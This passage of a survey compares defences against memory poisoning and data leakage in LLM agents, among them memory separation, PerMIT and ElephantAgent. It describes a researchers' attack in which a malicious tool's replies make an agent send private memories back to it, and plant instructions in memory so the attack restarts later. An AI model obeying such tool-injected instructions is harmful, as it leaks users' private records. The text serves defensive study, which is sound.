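MemLineage was one of the five defences that failed against the restored instruction file. It leaked data in all 10 trials of that attack and in all 10 trials with a changed tool description. These results are weak evidence of how well it tracks derived entries, because the first attack restored old content with valid signatures and the second changed a tool rather than a memory. Jin and colleagues also had to use someone else's implementation because the official code wasn't available.

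### Separate stores for users, agents and sessions

Most deployed products limit the spread of pollution more simply, by keeping each user's memory separate. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how three companies do this. OpenAI and Anthropic tie memories in ChatGPT and Claude to the user's account. ChatGPT's business workspaces also have a boundary around the organisation. Mem0 marks memory operations with identifiers for the user, agent, session and application. It keeps all memories in the same physical storage and filters each search by these identifiers.

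Separating users blocks attacks such as MINJA, which need a shared store. Separating agents can keep a coding assistant's notes away from a shopping assistant, and separating sessions can keep temporary notes out of later work, but both also make useful information harder to share. Mem0 stores memories together, so the application has to supply the correct identifiers.

Separation controls who can search a memory, but it doesn't remove planted or mistaken entries from a user's own memory or control where the agent sends what it finds. Gao and colleagues exploited the second gap with a malicious tool that lets an attacker collect a user's memories without accessing them directly. The tool's replies get the agent to call it again and include private memories in the request. Each reply mentions a new subject, so the memory system retrieves records about it.

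Agent software often allows only 5 to 20 tool calls per request, so the tool also leaves an instruction, either in the current conversation or in long-term memory, that restarts the attack later. The researchers tested the attack on a GPT-5-mini agent with 200 medical records from a public dataset in its memory.

| How the attack continued | Requests that called the tool | Records extracted |
|---|---|---|
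| The user kept calling the tool | 200 | 80.0% |
| Through the conversation | 20 | 47.0% |
| Through long-term memory | 1 | 76.5% |

The last result also required 200 ordinary requests on a subject related to the stored instruction. With less closely related requests, the attack still extracted 42 per cent of the records.

On the commercial platforms Dify and Coze, both using Mem0, the attack extracted between 29.5 and 67.5 per cent. Only three of the six tests exceeded 50 per cent, although the paper says most did. The researchers used their own agents and data, so no real users lost information. They studied only systems that search memory automatically after each tool reply. An agent that has to request a memory search may be less exposed.

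Adding a system prompt rule against sending private data reduced extraction from 80 to 32.5 per cent, and filtering the tool's replies reduced it to 54 per cent. Gao and colleagues recommend giving each tool access only to the kinds of memory it needs, but they didn't test this. A weather service, for example, might need the user's city but not their medical history.

PerMIT should make this attack much harder, because the planning model can't read the tool's replies and the tool can't give it new instructions. Neither group tested PerMIT against this attack. PerMIT might not stop an agent from sending something the user had typed to a tool that wasn't classed as sensitive.

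### How the designs compare

| Design | What it enforces | What it trusts | Pollution that remains | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text2Mem | Complete and permitted operations | The translation of the user's request | Any false note in the correct format | Benchmark planned |
| ElephantAgent | Memory and tool descriptions match the last recorded state | The hardware, the guard and the user's approvals | Anything the agent saves in the normal way | 2–7% more time on coding tasks |
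| PerMIT | Outside content stays hidden until someone approves it | The labels, the display and each approval | False or misused content that someone approved, and the user's own mistakes | Usefulness 0–6 points lower when the model decides than with perfect decisions |
| Separate stores | A search returns only entries with matching identifiers | The identifiers and filters | Everything already in the user's own memory | Not measured |

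PerMIT and ElephantAgent could work together. PerMIT's proofs assume that stored entries never change, but someone with access to the disk could alter a label or restore an approval that the user had deleted. ElephantAgent should detect such changes if its digest covers PerMIT's entries and labels. ElephantAgent would record the planted text in the software advisory as part of a valid state, but PerMIT would keep that text away from the planning model. With both in place, the user would have to approve manual changes to protected files and the outside content that the agent tries to use.
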